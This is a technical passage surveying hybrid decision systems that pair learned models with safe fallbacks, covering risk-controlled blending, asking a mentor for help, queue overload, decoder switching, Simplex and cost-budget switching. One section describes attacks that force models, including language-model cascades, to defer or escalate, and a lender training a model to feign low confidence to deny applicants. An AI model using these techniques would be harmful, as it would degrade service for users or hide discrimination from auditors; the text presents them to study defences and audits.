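min(π(a), β · π₀(a)).

A small cap β reproduces the safe policy, and a large one reproduces the new policy. The table applies the formula to a made-up example with a choice of three machines, A, B and C, which turn out to be wrong for 1%, 2% and 10% of jobs.

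| Policy | A | B | C | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe policy | 80% | 15% | 5% | 1.6% |
| Blend with β = 2 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 4.3% |
| Blend with β = 4 | 25% | 25% | 50% | 5.8% |
| New policy | 10% | 10% | 80% | 8.3% |

The operator can estimate the last column without running the new policy by reweighting the jobs recorded under the safe policy. The blend with β = 4 is ten times as likely to choose machine C as the safe policy is, so each recorded job on C counts ten times as much, while each job on A counts 0.31 times as much. The same reweighting is used after a distribution shift, but here the system causes the shift itself, so it can calculate the weights exactly instead of estimating them.

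The algorithm chooses β by starting from the smallest value and raising it in steps. At each step it computes the reweighted average loss, treating the next, unseen decision as having the worst possible loss and the largest possible weight. It stops when this average exceeds the target α and uses the last value that passed. With a target of 5% and plentiful data, the search would accept β = 2 in the example and reject β = 4.

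Prinster and colleagues proved that the expected loss of the next action is then at most

α + max(α, B − α) · ε,

where B is the largest possible loss and ε measures how much the chosen β changes if one calibration example is replaced. The bound is marginal, and it assumes that the kinds of input the system meets stay the same. The exact weights take too long to compute over many rounds, so the experiments used approximations that the theorem doesn't cover.

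In one experiment, a model chose which data points to learn from next, and some points broke an artificial constraint. On three datasets, the method kept violations at the target of 20% while the model's prediction error fell, sometimes below that of the uncontrolled version. In another experiment, a small language model proposed sequences in a task that imitates the design of biological molecules. Without control, the share of invalid proposals soon rose above 80%. Limiting that share to a level above 60% gave slightly better final results than no limit, probably because the system wasted fewer tests on invalid sequences.

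These limits are loose, and the mistakes they cover waste a test but do no lasting damage. A 5% limit on each of 200 actions allows an average of ten violations per episode. The method also needs a safe policy that sometimes tries other actions. An exact solver gives all its probability to one action, so β · π₀(a) is zero for every other action and the blend always chooses the solver's action.

### Asking for help when mistakes are permanent

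When a single mistake can be catastrophic, the total risk over the whole run has to be small, not just the average risk per decision. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor to show what they would do with the current input. Let μ(x, a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action a on input x. The chance of avoiding catastrophe over T decisions is the product of these values. The agent's regret is the mentor's product minus its own, so a regret near 1 means that the mentor would almost certainly have avoided catastrophe and the agent almost certainly would not.

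The agent never observes μ. To learn anything about new inputs, it relies on an assumption called local generalization, which limits the extra risk of using the mentor's advice for a similar input x′:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · distance(x, x′),

where m(x) is the mentor's action on x and L is a constant.

Even with this assumption, Plaut and colleagues proved that if the share of decisions on which an agent consults the mentor shrinks to zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1. In their proof, they divide the inputs, which are numbers between 0 and 1, into many short sections. In each section one action is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and advice about one section doesn't help the agent choose in the next.

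With a million decisions, 10,000 sections, L = 1 and at most 1,000 consultations, at least 9,000 sections remain unexplored. The agent can only guess in those sections, so it makes about 450,000 wrong choices. Under the assumption, the average risk of each wrong choice is only 1 in 40,000, but 450,000 such risks leave a chance of survival of about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000. The mentor would have survived with certainty. The theorem doesn't cover a system that keeps deferring 5% of its decisions, because that share never shrinks, but this alone doesn't make the system safe.

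The result changes if the agent knows a limited class of policies that contains the mentor's. The class must be learnable in the ordinary setting where no mistake is permanent, which requires a finite Littlestone dimension, a measure of how many mistakes an adversary can force a learner to make. A weaker condition, finite VC dimension, is enough if the inputs are not too concentrated on any few points. In either case, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret and share of decisions that need the mentor both approach zero as T grows.

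At each step, the algorithm does the following:

1. It selects a policy from the class, favouring those that have agreed with the mentor so far, and looks up that policy's action for the current input.
2. It finds the nearest earlier input on which it asked for help because of unfamiliarity and the mentor chose that same action.
3. If the distance is above a set limit, it asks the mentor and follows the answer. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

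It also consults the mentor at random moments to keep learning which policies are right. The learning limits the number of mistakes, and the distance rule limits the risk each one adds, because an action the mentor chose at distance r adds at most L · r. Over a long enough run, the number of mistakes times the risk each adds becomes as small as desired.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that also have to earn rewards, in a world where actions determine later states and nobody resets the agent after a mistake. The paper compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. Some earlier definitions measured only how well an agent did in the states it reached, so an agent stuck in a hopeless state could count as performing perfectly.

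Their proof has three stages. It first converts an algorithm that receives the right answer after every decision into one that receives it only on request. It then adds the distance rule to avoid catastrophe. Finally, it shows that any algorithm with this safety property also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor, because departing from the mentor's path can lose at most the reward of the remaining steps. If the total extra risk over 10,000 steps is 0.1% and each step earns at most 1, the expected loss is at most about 10. Regret per step and the rate of requests both approach zero.

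The rate of asking falls very slowly when an input has many features. In the 2025 bounds, it falls in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the length of the run and n is the number of dimensions. Ignoring constants and slower-growing terms, halving the rate takes a run 16 times as long with one dimension, and about four million times as long with ten. An agent that starts with a set of recorded examples could ask less often, because it would not have to explore every region by asking.

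The rule for asking uses the distance from the nearest familiar input, whereas an entropy threshold uses the uncertainty in the model's output. In the earlier ReLU example, the training data covered queue lengths up to 2. At a length of 10, entropy was almost zero, but the distance from the nearest familiar input would be 8. When two actions are equally good on a familiar input, entropy is high, but the distance rule gives no reason to ask.

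The distance rule also triggers less often over time, because each answer from the mentor about an unfamiliar input makes nearby inputs familiar. By contrast, a system with a fixed component and a fixed entropy threshold keeps deferring the same inputs whenever they appear.

The theorems assume a distance between inputs that accurately reflects which ones call for the same action. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which remains an open problem, and they don't consider the algorithm ready for practical use. The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so if the mentor would cause a catastrophe in one run out of ten, an agent with almost no regret may do the same.

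## Delay, overload and forced deferral

A mentor or solver that always gives the right action is useful only if it answers in time. The scheduler's limit of 101 ms per decision assumes that the solver is free whenever the system calls it, and its average of 6 ms excludes waiting time.

Suppose 100 jobs arrive each second and there is one solver, which takes 100 ms per call. The load on the solver is the share of its time that the calls would fill:

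load = jobs per second × deferral rate × seconds per call.

At a 5% deferral rate the load is 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5, so the solver is idle half the time. At 10% the load is 1.0, so the solver has no spare time to catch up after a busy spell, and the queue never reaches a steady state.

Waiting times become long well before that point. If jobs arrive independently at random times and every call takes s seconds, the average wait for the solver is

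s × load / (2 × (1 − load)).

*GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives the corresponding formula for calls whose lengths are exponentially distributed with the same average. Those waits are twice as long.

| Deferral rate | Load | Average wait for the solver | Average time over all decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.50 | 50 ms | 8.5 ms |
| 8% | 0.80 | 200 ms | 25 ms |
| 9% | 0.90 | 450 ms | 51 ms |
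| 9.5% | 0.95 | 950 ms | 101 ms |
| 9.9% | 0.99 | 4,950 ms | 501 ms |
| 10% | 1.00 | grows without limit | grows without limit |

Even in the first row, the average doesn't show how slow some decisions are. About one deferred job in twenty waits more than 200 ms and so takes over 300 ms in total, and no finite limit on the delay holds for every job. If the calibration set was small, the deferral rate may also be well above the planned 5%.

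Distribution shift makes this worse because it raises the entropy of many inputs at once. Suppose unfamiliar jobs push the deferral rate to 12% for ten minutes. Calls reach the solver at 12 per second but it completes only 10, so by the end 1,200 jobs are queued and the newest will wait two minutes. After the rate returns to 5%, the solver needs another four minutes to clear the queue. The average deferral rate for the day would still be only 5.05%. The delay falls on the jobs that most need the solver, because the learned component is least prepared for them. A more severe shift could overwhelm any reasonable reserve. If the system deferred 85% of jobs, as the most cautious method did under hard shift in the engineering tests by Lawal and colleagues, it would need nine solvers instead of one.

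### Decoder switching in quantum computers

In quantum computing, a fallback that is too slow can halt the whole computation. Quantum bits constantly pick up errors, so the machine keeps measuring them for signs of error, and an ordinary computer program called a decoder works out which errors probably occurred. Current superconducting machines produce a new round of measurements about every microsecond. Some operations can't proceed until the decoder has processed all earlier rounds, and more rounds arrive during the wait. If decoding a round takes f times as long as producing it, each backlog is about f times as large as the last. With f = 1.1, the backlog grows nearly 14,000-fold over 100 such operations.

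*Decoder Switching* (Toshio, Kishi and colleagues, 2025) combines a fast "weak" decoder with a slow "strong" one to avoid choosing between speed and accuracy. The weak decoder finds the most likely pattern of errors and computes a confidence score. The strong decoder uses more information about how errors are related, and its answer replaces the weak decoder's when the score is below a threshold. In the main tests, the score measured how much better the best explanation of the measurements was than the best one with the opposite effect on the stored data, so it is closer to a margin than to entropy.

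In the simulations, the switching rate was almost proportional to the weak decoder's error rate, so a more accurate weak decoder also reduces the load on the strong one. When the hardware's error rate was low enough, both rates fell exponentially with increasing code distance, which is the smallest number of physical errors that can corrupt the stored data without detection.

In the simplest arrangement, one decoder processes the whole backlog before the computation continues. This is unstable because a longer backlog is more likely to contain a doubtful stretch that triggers the strong decoder, which makes the next backlog even longer. Toshio and colleagues simulated a strong decoder that took ten times as long per round as the hardware. The simulation avoided runaway backlogs over 10,000 operations only if the switching rate was about 1 in 10,000 or lower.

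Their solution runs the decoders in parallel. The weak decoder continues with the newest data while the strong decoder works on the doubtful stretch alone. They proved that two conditions are enough to prevent the backlog from growing on average. The weak decoder must be faster than the hardware, and

switching rate × (r/d) × (strong decoder's time per round / hardware's time per round) ≤ 1.

Here the switching rate is the chance of a switch in each window of d rounds, and r is the number of rounds handed over in each switch. The left-hand side is the strong decoder's load, the same quantity as the load on the scheduler's solver. If the weak decoder takes 0.7 times as long per round as the hardware and the strong decoder takes ten times as long, the switching rate can be at most 2.3%.

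The proof compares average rates of work, so it doesn't limit the longest backlog. It also allows a load of exactly 1, at which a queue with random arrivals would not reach a steady state. In Toshio and colleagues' simulations, no backlog grew without bound at switching rates below the limit, but they recommend staying under half of it to avoid a marked slowdown. The theorem covers one block of encoded data. If many blocks share a strong decoder, the permitted switching rate for each is divided by the number of blocks. A fault that made the whole machine noisier would raise all their switching rates together.

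The accuracy results come entirely from simulation. At distance 11, the largest tested, the pair's error rate was 3.6 times lower than the weak decoder's and 1.3 times lower than the strong decoder's. The pair was more accurate than the strong decoder because the weak decoder made fewer errors than the strong one when its confidence was fairly high. For an error rate of one in a trillion, which large computations typically need, Toshio and colleagues estimate about four switches per trillion windows. They caution that this estimate extrapolates far beyond the codes they simulated.

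### Attacks that force deferral

An attacker can harm a hybrid without causing any wrong answers, by raising the uncertainty score so that the system always takes the slow path. Unlike ordinary flooding, this does not require more requests. If the scheduler always deferred a share a of its jobs and deferred the rest 5% of the time, the overall deferral rate would be a + 0.05(1 − a). That reaches 10% when a is 5.3%, so an attacker who controlled one job in 19 could saturate the solver.

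Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020), in *A Panda?*, studied this threat in multi-exit networks, which can answer at several intermediate layers and skip the remaining layers once entropy is low enough or confidence high enough. The attacker could make small changes to input images, for instance through a compromised camera. In the strongest version, the attacker also knew every detail of the network.

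The measure of efficiency was near 1 if the network stopped very early on most inputs and 0 if it never did. The attack reduced efficiency by 90% to 100%. In one network, it fell from 0.77 to 0.01, and accuracy fell from 88% to 13%. A variant designed to preserve accuracy left accuracy at 81% and efficiency at 0.02. Attacks designed to cause wrong answers often made the network faster, because it became confident in those answers and stopped sooner.

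Hong and colleagues also split a network, running the first part on a small device and the rest in the cloud. On two image datasets, the attack raised the share of inputs sent to the cloud from 5% to 96% and from 67% to 99.97%. Average delay rose from 0.5 ms and 7.4 ms, respectively, to about 11 ms on both. Hong and colleagues describe this as a 1.5- to 5-fold amplification. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that this figure compares the added delay with the roughly 2 ms the attacker spends on each image. Compared with normal operation, the delay grew about 22-fold on the first dataset and 1.5-fold on the second.

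An attacker with less knowledge did less damage. The first network's efficiency fell from 0.77 to 0.62 with a single reusable change, and to 0.63 with changes prepared on a different type of network.

The *GateDrain* experiments added a shared queue. A small classifier on the device answered in 1.3 ms, and uncertain images went to a cloud model that took 27.4 ms. The attack raised the share sent to the cloud from 46.3% to 99.9%. This only about doubled the cloud work per attacked request, but other users had to wait in the same queue. Gu and colleagues calculate that at 50 requests per second, the cloud server reaches capacity when the attacker controls half of the requests. In the main simulation, 99th-percentile latency for ordinary users rose 10.46-fold. The survey reports increases from 2.26-fold to 12.8-fold across four arrival patterns, so the effect depends heavily on how close the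 server already is to capacity.

Chains of language models have a similar weakness. *When Efficiency Backfires* (Sun, Chen and Li, 2026) tested chains in which a separate small model judges whether the first answer is good enough or a larger model should take over. An attacker who knew the internal models and could add text to a query increased token use by up to 148.9% and running time by up to 108.9%. In the main tests without that knowledge, the attack mostly lowered accuracy by making the chain stop too early, and token use usually fell.

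Defences that try to recognise or neutralise manipulated inputs have only partly worked. Adversarial training raised the efficiency of Hong and colleagues' network under attack from 0.01 to about 0.32. But on ordinary images it reduced efficiency from 0.77 to between 0.53 and 0.61, and accuracy from 89% to 72%. Sun and colleagues found that the strongest setting of one text filter stopped about 80% of attacks but interfered with 46% of ordinary queries. A gentler filter stopped about a quarter of attacks and interfered with 6.5% of ordinary queries. Sun and colleagues advise operators to watch for abnormal rates of escalation, which would reveal an overload but not necessarily its cause.

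### Deferral as a way to refuse service

The operator can also misuse the trigger. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender who wants to turn away certain applicants without openly rejecting them. The lender trains the model to report low confidence for those applicants, then sends them to a review so slow or demanding that many give up. Regulators see few rejections, and the lender can present the reviews as caution.

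One test targeted loan applicants under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted to pay for home improvements. Lowering the model's confidence for this group left its accuracy almost unchanged, at 93.7% within the group and 91.8% overall, so an audit of accuracy would not reveal the problem.

An audit of calibration can reveal the manipulation, because the model is right far more often on this group than its reported confidence implies. To keep the operator from inventing confidence scores for the auditor, Rabanser and colleagues use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the data behind it:

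1. The operator commits to one model, which fixes it for the rest of the audit without disclosing it.
2. The operator runs that model on the auditor's reference data and proves that the confidence scores really come from it.
3. The protocol sorts the answers into bands by confidence and compares average confidence with accuracy in each band.
4. The auditor learns only whether every band's gap is below a public limit.

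In the loan test, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.9 to 2.9 percentage points, and it reached 11.4 points in the band that contained the targeted applicants. The proof took 0.42 seconds per applicant. The proof for a large network that estimated age from photographs took 333 seconds and 1.27 GB of communication per image, so an audit with 1,000 images would take almost four days.

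The audit only works if the reference data include enough people from the targeted group. Detection became less reliable as Rabanser and colleagues removed those people from the data. A failed audit doesn't prove bad intent, because models that nobody manipulated can also be poorly calibrated, especially policies trained on rewards.

### Responses to overload

An operator has to decide in advance what the system does when the fallback is at capacity. The table shows four options for the scheduler in the extreme case where all 100 jobs per second exceed the threshold. The second and third rows assume a cap of 8 solver calls per second.

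| Response | What happens | Guarantee kept | Guarantee given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue every call | After one minute, a new job faces a nine-minute wait | The solver decides every uncertain job | Any limit on decision time |
| Cap the calls | The solver decides 8 jobs per second and the learned component 92 | A limit on decision time | The solver decides every uncertain job |
| Use a cheaper second fallback | The solver decides 8 jobs per second and a simple rule 92 | A limit on decision time, with no uncertain decision left to the learned component | The solver's accuracy |
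| Stop safely | The system starts no new jobs | No uncertain decision takes effect | Continued service |

Queueing preserves accuracy only if a late answer is still correct. If a job waits nine minutes for the solver, the machine the solver would have chosen at the start may be busy.

A cap on solver calls can give a worst-case limit on how long each admitted call takes. Suppose the system keeps an allowance of at most five calls, which drops by one with each call and refills at eight per second. It admits at most 5 + 8W calls in any period of W seconds. The solver can complete 10 per second, so it never has more than five calls' worth of work outstanding, and every admitted call finishes within 500 ms. This holds for any sequence of jobs, including one that an attacker chose.

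Capping deferrals reduces accuracy. Suppose the component is wrong on 20% of the jobs it would otherwise defer. In the milder overload with a 12% deferral rate, the cap sends four jobs per second back to the component, and the total error rises from 0.38% to 1.14%. A certificate for the decisions the component normally keeps doesn't cover these extra ones, because their entropy is above τ.

*GateDrain* (Gu and colleagues) proposes a defence that combines a cap for each user with reserved capacity and priority for authenticated users. Refused requests receive the device's original answer. An attacker can get around the individual caps by opening many accounts, so the design also offers a shared cap for all unauthenticated users. Opening more accounts doesn't get around the shared cap, but it also blocks requests from legitimate unauthenticated users.

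In their survey, Gu and colleagues favour caps partly because a cap works without having to detect an attack. A cap applies to every input, whereas an attacker can learn to evade a detector. But each cap protects only its own stage, so capping stages separately doesn't cap the whole system. The survey also describes an attack on a pipeline of several models with limited buffers. The pipeline could either let its throughput fall from 0.578 to 0.006 inputs per second or discard 96.7% of its data.

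A second fallback avoids that choice if it is fast enough for the worst load. A hand-written rule that takes 5 ms could handle 200 jobs per second, twice the scheduler's total traffic. The operator would need to measure the rule's errors on the jobs that overflow.

A safe stop requires a state in which waiting does no harm. The scheduler can hold new jobs for a while, but an aircraft's controller can't stop making decisions in flight. Where a safe stop is possible, anyone who can force deferrals can trigger it and shut the system down.

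## What a worst-case guarantee requires

A cap on solver calls limits delay for any sequence of jobs because the cap does not depend on the entropy score. A limit on the worst loss must not depend on the score either.

### Certain and wrong

Suppose that on one input the learned component gives probability 1 to an action with the largest possible loss, L. Its entropy is then 0. The system keeps a decision whenever H(p) ≤ τ, so with any threshold τ ≥ 0 it keeps this one and incurs the loss L. Entropy is never negative, so a negative threshold would defer every decision. No other threshold brings the hybrid's worst loss below L.

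In exact arithmetic, a softmax with finite outputs never gives an action a probability of exactly 1, so a threshold of 0 would defer every decision. A positive threshold still fails once the entropy of a wrong decision drops below it, which the theorem on ReLU networks makes likely far from the training data. Rounding can also make the entropy exactly 0. In single-precision arithmetic, numbers below about 10⁻⁴⁵ become 0, so with two actions this happens once the outputs differ by more than about 104.

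Any score calculated from the output probabilities, including the maximum probability and the margin, has the same weakness. If the component gives the same probabilities for an input where its action is right and one where it is disastrous, a rule that uses only those probabilities must treat both inputs alike. A certificate for the average error rate limits how often disasters happen but not how bad they are.

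A worst-case guarantee therefore has to depend on something the system can establish without relying on the component's confidence. The system might verify that the answer is correct, that the fallback can still recover from the current state, or that the total cost is within a budget. The distance rule in the asking-for-help theorems also qualifies, because it depends on the input, not the component's output.

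### Checking the answer

The simplest design runs the learned component, checks its answer and calls the fallback if the check fails. Suppose the scheduler's component takes 1 ms, the check 2 ms and the solver 100 ms. A decision then takes 3 ms if the answer passes and 103 ms if it fails. If 5% of answers fail, the average is 3 + 0.05 × 100 = 8 ms. The entropy trigger averages 6 ms but lets through 2,850 errors per million decisions, all of which the check catches.

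The guarantee requires only that the check never accept a wrong answer. If it sometimes rejects a right one, the system loses time but not accuracy. If the component were always wrong, every job would go to the solver, and none would take more than 103 ms as long as a solver was free. Keeping one free at 100 jobs per second would require more than ten solvers. The solver's own errors remain unless the system also checks the solver's answers.

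This design suits tasks where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. If a job must finish before a deadline on a machine with enough memory, the system can verify both conditions quickly. Confirming that a machine is the best choice is harder, because it usually requires comparing that machine with all the alternatives, as the solver does.

Some optimisation problems allow a quick check of quality as well. In a linear program, which minimises a linear cost under linear constraints, any valid solution to a companion problem called the dual gives a lower bound on the cost. If a proposed plan costs 100 and the dual solution gives a bound of 98, the plan is at most about 2% more expensive than the best one. A learned component can propose both solutions, and checking them only requires substituting them into the formulas. By contrast, a program can't verify a diagnosis from a scan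 alone, because the scan may not contain the information needed to confirm it.

When the result depends on the future, the system can only check an action against a prediction. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSABR*, describe a video-streaming controller for Starlink, a satellite internet service whose speed can fall abruptly when the connection moves between satellites. A learned policy requests one of six bitrates for the next four seconds of video. A separate model makes a cautious prediction of the connection's capacity, and the system accepts the request if

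size of the video segment / predicted capacity ≤ seconds of video in the buffer − safety margin.

Otherwise, it uses the highest lower bitrate that passes, or the lowest available if none does.

Four seconds of video at 120 megabits per second amount to 480 megabits. Suppose the buffer holds 10 seconds, the safety margin is 2 seconds and the predicted capacity is 70 megabits per second. The download should take 6.9 seconds, so the request passes. If the connection slows to 40 megabits per second, the download takes 12 seconds and playback stalls for two seconds.

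On recorded Starlink speeds, the check changed 4.3% of requests and reduced the share of sessions with more than ten seconds of stalling from 17.3% to 7.2%. But even with the best of four prediction methods, 20.5% of the decisions the check let through broke the condition at the actual speed. In the slowest 30% of samples, the predicted capacity was too high 69.3% of the time.

A conventional planning rule without a learned policy had long stalls in 3.8% of sessions, and its quality score was 1.4% lower. The check made the learned policy safer, but not as safe as this simpler rule. A perfect prediction could not rule out stalls, because even the lowest bitrate needs a working connection.

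Entropy can help decide when a check is worth running. In the scheduler example, a check takes 2 ms and saves 100 ms if the answer passes, so it saves time on average whenever the answer has more than a 2% chance of passing. If the check took 40 ms, the system should call the solver directly when that chance was below 40%. This can't let through a wrong answer from the learned component. But if the system accepted answers unchecked because entropy was low, wrong answers could again get through.

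### Handing over while recovery is possible

A controller often has no single answer to check, because an action that is harmless now may lead to an accident several seconds later. The Simplex architecture therefore pairs an unverified, high-performance controller with a simpler, certified one. A monitor switches to the simpler controller before the system leaves the states from which it can recover.

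A state is recoverable if the fallback, starting from that state, would keep the system safe from then on under any disturbances the assumptions allow. The monitor lets the learned component act only if every state that could follow is recoverable. Otherwise, the fallback acts. If the system starts in a recoverable state, it will stay in recoverable states however bad the learned component is, because the permitted learned actions and the fallback's actions lead only to recoverable states.

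A vehicle approaching a wall at 10 m/s, with brakes that can slow it by 5 m/s every second, needs v²/(2b) = 100/10 = 10 m to stop. The monitor must switch to the fallback before the wall is that close, because the learned controller might accelerate before the next check. If checks are 0.1 seconds apart and the vehicle can gain 2 m/s every second, it may travel 1.01 m and reach 10.2 m/s before the next check. It would then need 10.40 m to stop, so the fallback must take over when the wall is less than 11.41 m away. If the fallback takes another 0.1 seconds to respond and the vehicle might still be accelerating, this distance rises to 12.86 m.

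An entropy trigger has no such deadline. The learned controller may become uncertain and hand over at 8 m, when the brakes can no longer prevent a collision, or it may be very uncertain at 50 m, when the vehicle is in no danger. The system can still use high entropy to hand over earlier than the monitor requires, since the fallback is safe from any recoverable state, but it must never use low entropy to delay a handover.

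The guarantee depends on the model of the vehicle. On a wet road where the brakes slow it by only 3 m/s², the stopping distance from 10 m/s is 16.7 m, so a monitor set for dry roads would switch to the fallback too late. The calculation also requires accurate sensors and a limit on how far each action can move the system. For a complicated system, finding the recoverable states may be harder than designing the fallback.

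*A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* describes several related methods. A shield rejects or replaces single actions that would break a formal safety rule. A predictive safety filter uses a model of the system to adjust the proposed action until it satisfies the limits. In Recovery RL, a learned network estimates the chance of a future violation, and a recovery policy takes over when the estimate is too high. That network can also be confidently wrong, so Recovery RL is open to the same objection as entropy.

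### CALF-Wrapper

CALF-Wrapper, the method that *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* proposes, makes a different promise. It assumes a fallback that eventually brings the system to a goal, such as a pendulum balanced upright, and keeps it there. The wrapper lets a learned policy make some of the decisions and still reaches the goal. It uses the policy's critic, a network trained to estimate future reward from the current state. A reference value starts at the critic's estimate for the initial state, and at each step the wrapper does the following:

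1. If the system is at the goal, it uses the fallback.
2. Otherwise, if the critic's estimate is at least ν above the reference value, it uses the learned policy and raises the reference value to the new estimate.
3. If the estimate fails this test, it uses the learned policy anyway with probability ρ_t, which shrinks over time.
4. In all other cases, it uses the fallback.

*A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (first version, May 2025) gives a short proof. If the critic's estimates are bounded above, the reference value can rise by ν only a finite number of times. The probabilities ρ_t have a finite sum, for example p + pλ + pλ² + … = p/(1 − λ), so with probability 1 the random rule also selects the learned policy only a finite number of times. After some point the fallback makes every decision, and the system reaches the goal as it would have under the fallback alone.

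The critic need not be accurate, and an operator can impose the maximum by capping its output, for instance at 0 if rewards are never positive. The demanding assumption is that the fallback has at least some fixed chance, say 95%, of reaching the goal from every possible state. However badly an attempt was going, the fallback would still have that chance, so it could never fail for good. The assumption therefore rules out permanent mistakes, which Simplex is designed to prevent.

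The proof also doesn't give a useful time limit. In the pendulum task, ν was 0.0155 and the critic's maximum was 0. With an initial estimate of −300, the reference value could rise more than 19,000 times, but an episode lasts only 200 steps. Both versions give bounds on the time needed and on the distance from the goal, under further assumptions about how quickly the fallback works. The November 2026 version doesn't calculate these bounds in its experiments.

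The experiments covered the pendulum and three other simulated tasks. A cart had to swing a pole upright, an underwater vehicle had to reach an opening at the surface while avoiding a contaminated zone, and a robot could collect a moving treasure on the way to its goal. The table gives average rewards with the strongest learned policy, followed by the share of 100 episodes that ended at the goal. The random rule alone would choose the learned policy on 0%, 10% and 70% of steps under the three settings.

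| Task | Fallback alone | Conservative (0%) | Guarded (10%) | High (70%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −373; 100% | −215; 100% | −203; 100% | −274; 92% |
| Cart and pole | −763; 100% | −665; 100% | −481; 100% | −440; 100% |
| Underwater vehicle | −660; 100% | −560; 100% | −498; 100% | −522; 100% |
| Treasure robot | −30; 100% | 23; 100% | 33; 100% | 34; 6% |

The theorem covers all three settings but sets no deadline. Under the high setting, the robot was at its goal at the end of only 6% of episodes. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps, and at the last step the random rule still had a 47% chance of choosing the learned policy.

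A guarantee of reaching the goal also doesn't restrict what happens on the way. The wrapper does not detect or prevent violations of safety constraints, so the underwater vehicle can still cross the contaminated zone. With the weakest learned policy, the conservative setting brought the vehicle to its goal every time, but the average reward was −1,148, compared with −660 for the fallback alone, even though the learned policy supplied only about 11% of the actions in those episodes.

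An operator could use entropy in the third step. The theorem allows the probability to depend on the state, as long as it stays below a limit with a finite sum. The wrapper could therefore use the full probability when entropy is low and a smaller one when entropy is high, without changing the guarantee.

### Limiting the total cost

A system can be guaranteed to stay within a budget of money or time if its fallback can always finish the task using no more than a known amount. Suppose the budget is 110 and the fallback needs at most 10 to finish from any state. The learned component may act as long as the amount used so far, plus the most its next action could use, is at most 100. The total then can't exceed 110, even if every learned decision is bad. This is the same idea as recoverability, applied to a budget instead of physical safety.

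If the task has no fixed end, a fixed limit on total cost won't work, so the guarantee is usually a ratio. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that combine fallible predictions with formal guarantees. Consistency is the largest ratio of the algorithm's cost to the best possible cost in hindsight when the prediction is exact. Robustness is the largest such ratio for any prediction. An algorithm that is 1.5-consistent and 10-robust has a cost of at most 1.5 times the optimum when the prediction is perfect, and at most ten times the optimum whatever the prediction.

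*Chasing Convex Bodies and Functions with Black-Box Advice* (Christianson, Handina and Wierman, 2022) defines consistency slightly differently, as a limit on the algorithm's cost relative to the cost of following the learned advice. It studies decisions such as how many servers to run in a data centre. At each step, the system learns the current cost of every option, but not later costs. It then chooses an option and incurs a further cost for any change from its previous choice.

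Without these movement costs, the system could simply take whichever algorithm's decision had the lower cost at every step. But if the learned algorithm would run 10 servers and the robust one 100, each switch between them means starting or stopping 90 machines. A system that switched whenever the other algorithm looked slightly better could therefore have a far higher total cost than either algorithm alone.

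Their switching method gives each algorithm a growing budget. In its simplest form, it works like this:

1. Follow the learned algorithm until its total cost would pass 1.
2. Follow the robust algorithm until its total cost would pass 2.
3. Return to the learned algorithm until its total would pass 4, then to the robust one until its total would pass 8, and continue doubling.

These totals are the costs each algorithm would have incurred running alone from the start, so the system must be able to calculate both. The cost of a switch is at most the sum of the two totals, because each total already includes the cost of moving from the common starting point to that algorithm's current position.

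Suppose the run ends during the third period with the learned algorithm. The four earlier periods cost at most 1, 3, 6 and 12, including the switches. The last period costs at most 8 for the switch plus the learned algorithm's total cost, so the system's cost is at most 30 plus that total. The total must exceed 4, because the learned algorithm's second budget has run out. The ratio of the system's cost to the learned algorithm's is therefore below 1 + 30/4 = 8.5. Wherever the run ends, the system costs at most nine times as much as either algorithm, provided the robust one costs at least 1 in total. If the robust algorithm is itself within a factor C of the optimum, the system is 9C-robust.

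The operator can favour the learned algorithm by giving it larger budgets. One choice lowers the limit relative to the learned algorithm from 9 to 4.1 but raises the limit relative to the robust one to 53.5. Christianson and colleagues proved that, for the general problem, no method that only switches between the learned advice and a deterministic robust algorithm can get the first limit below 3 and keep the second finite. They get below 3 by choosing points between the two proposals. In ordinary Euclidean space, this brings the first limit as close to √2 as desired while the second stays finite. Choosing a point in between works, at least approximately, when the decision is a number of servers, but a scheduler can't send a job to a point between two machines.

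Under the fixed budget of 110, the system could also call the fallback whenever entropy was high, as long as what each call used counted toward the budget. With alternating budgets, extra switches would need a new proof, because the existing one accounts only for the switches that the budgets cause.

### Trust that only falls

Li, Yang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Equipping Black-Box Policies with Model-Based Advice for Stable Nonlinear Control* that a fixed blend of two stabilising controllers can be unstable. For example, let x and y be two errors that a controller should bring to zero. The first controller sets the next x to 4y and the next y to 0. The second sets the next x to 0 and the next y to 4x. Either controller alone removes both errors in two steps. Their average sets the next x to 2y and the next y to 2x, so errors that both start at 1 double at every step.

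Their controller instead lowers its trust in the learned policy over time. The action is

λ × learned policy's action + (1 − λ) × stabilising controller's action,

where λ starts at 1 and falls by at least a fixed amount at every step until it reaches 0 or the system reaches its target. With a decrease of at least 0.01, the stabilising controller has full control after at most 100 steps. Engineers design that controller from a linear approximation of the system.

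The theorem guarantees that the state then approaches the target exponentially fast, provided that the part of the system the linear approximation misses is small. It also assumes that the learned policy's error is at most a fixed multiple of the distance from the target, so the guarantee depends partly on the learned policy. The state may move far away before it settles, because the bound contains a factor that can grow exponentially with the number of steps before the handover is complete. If that factor were multiplied by 1.5 at each step, it would exceed 10¹⁷ after 100 steps.

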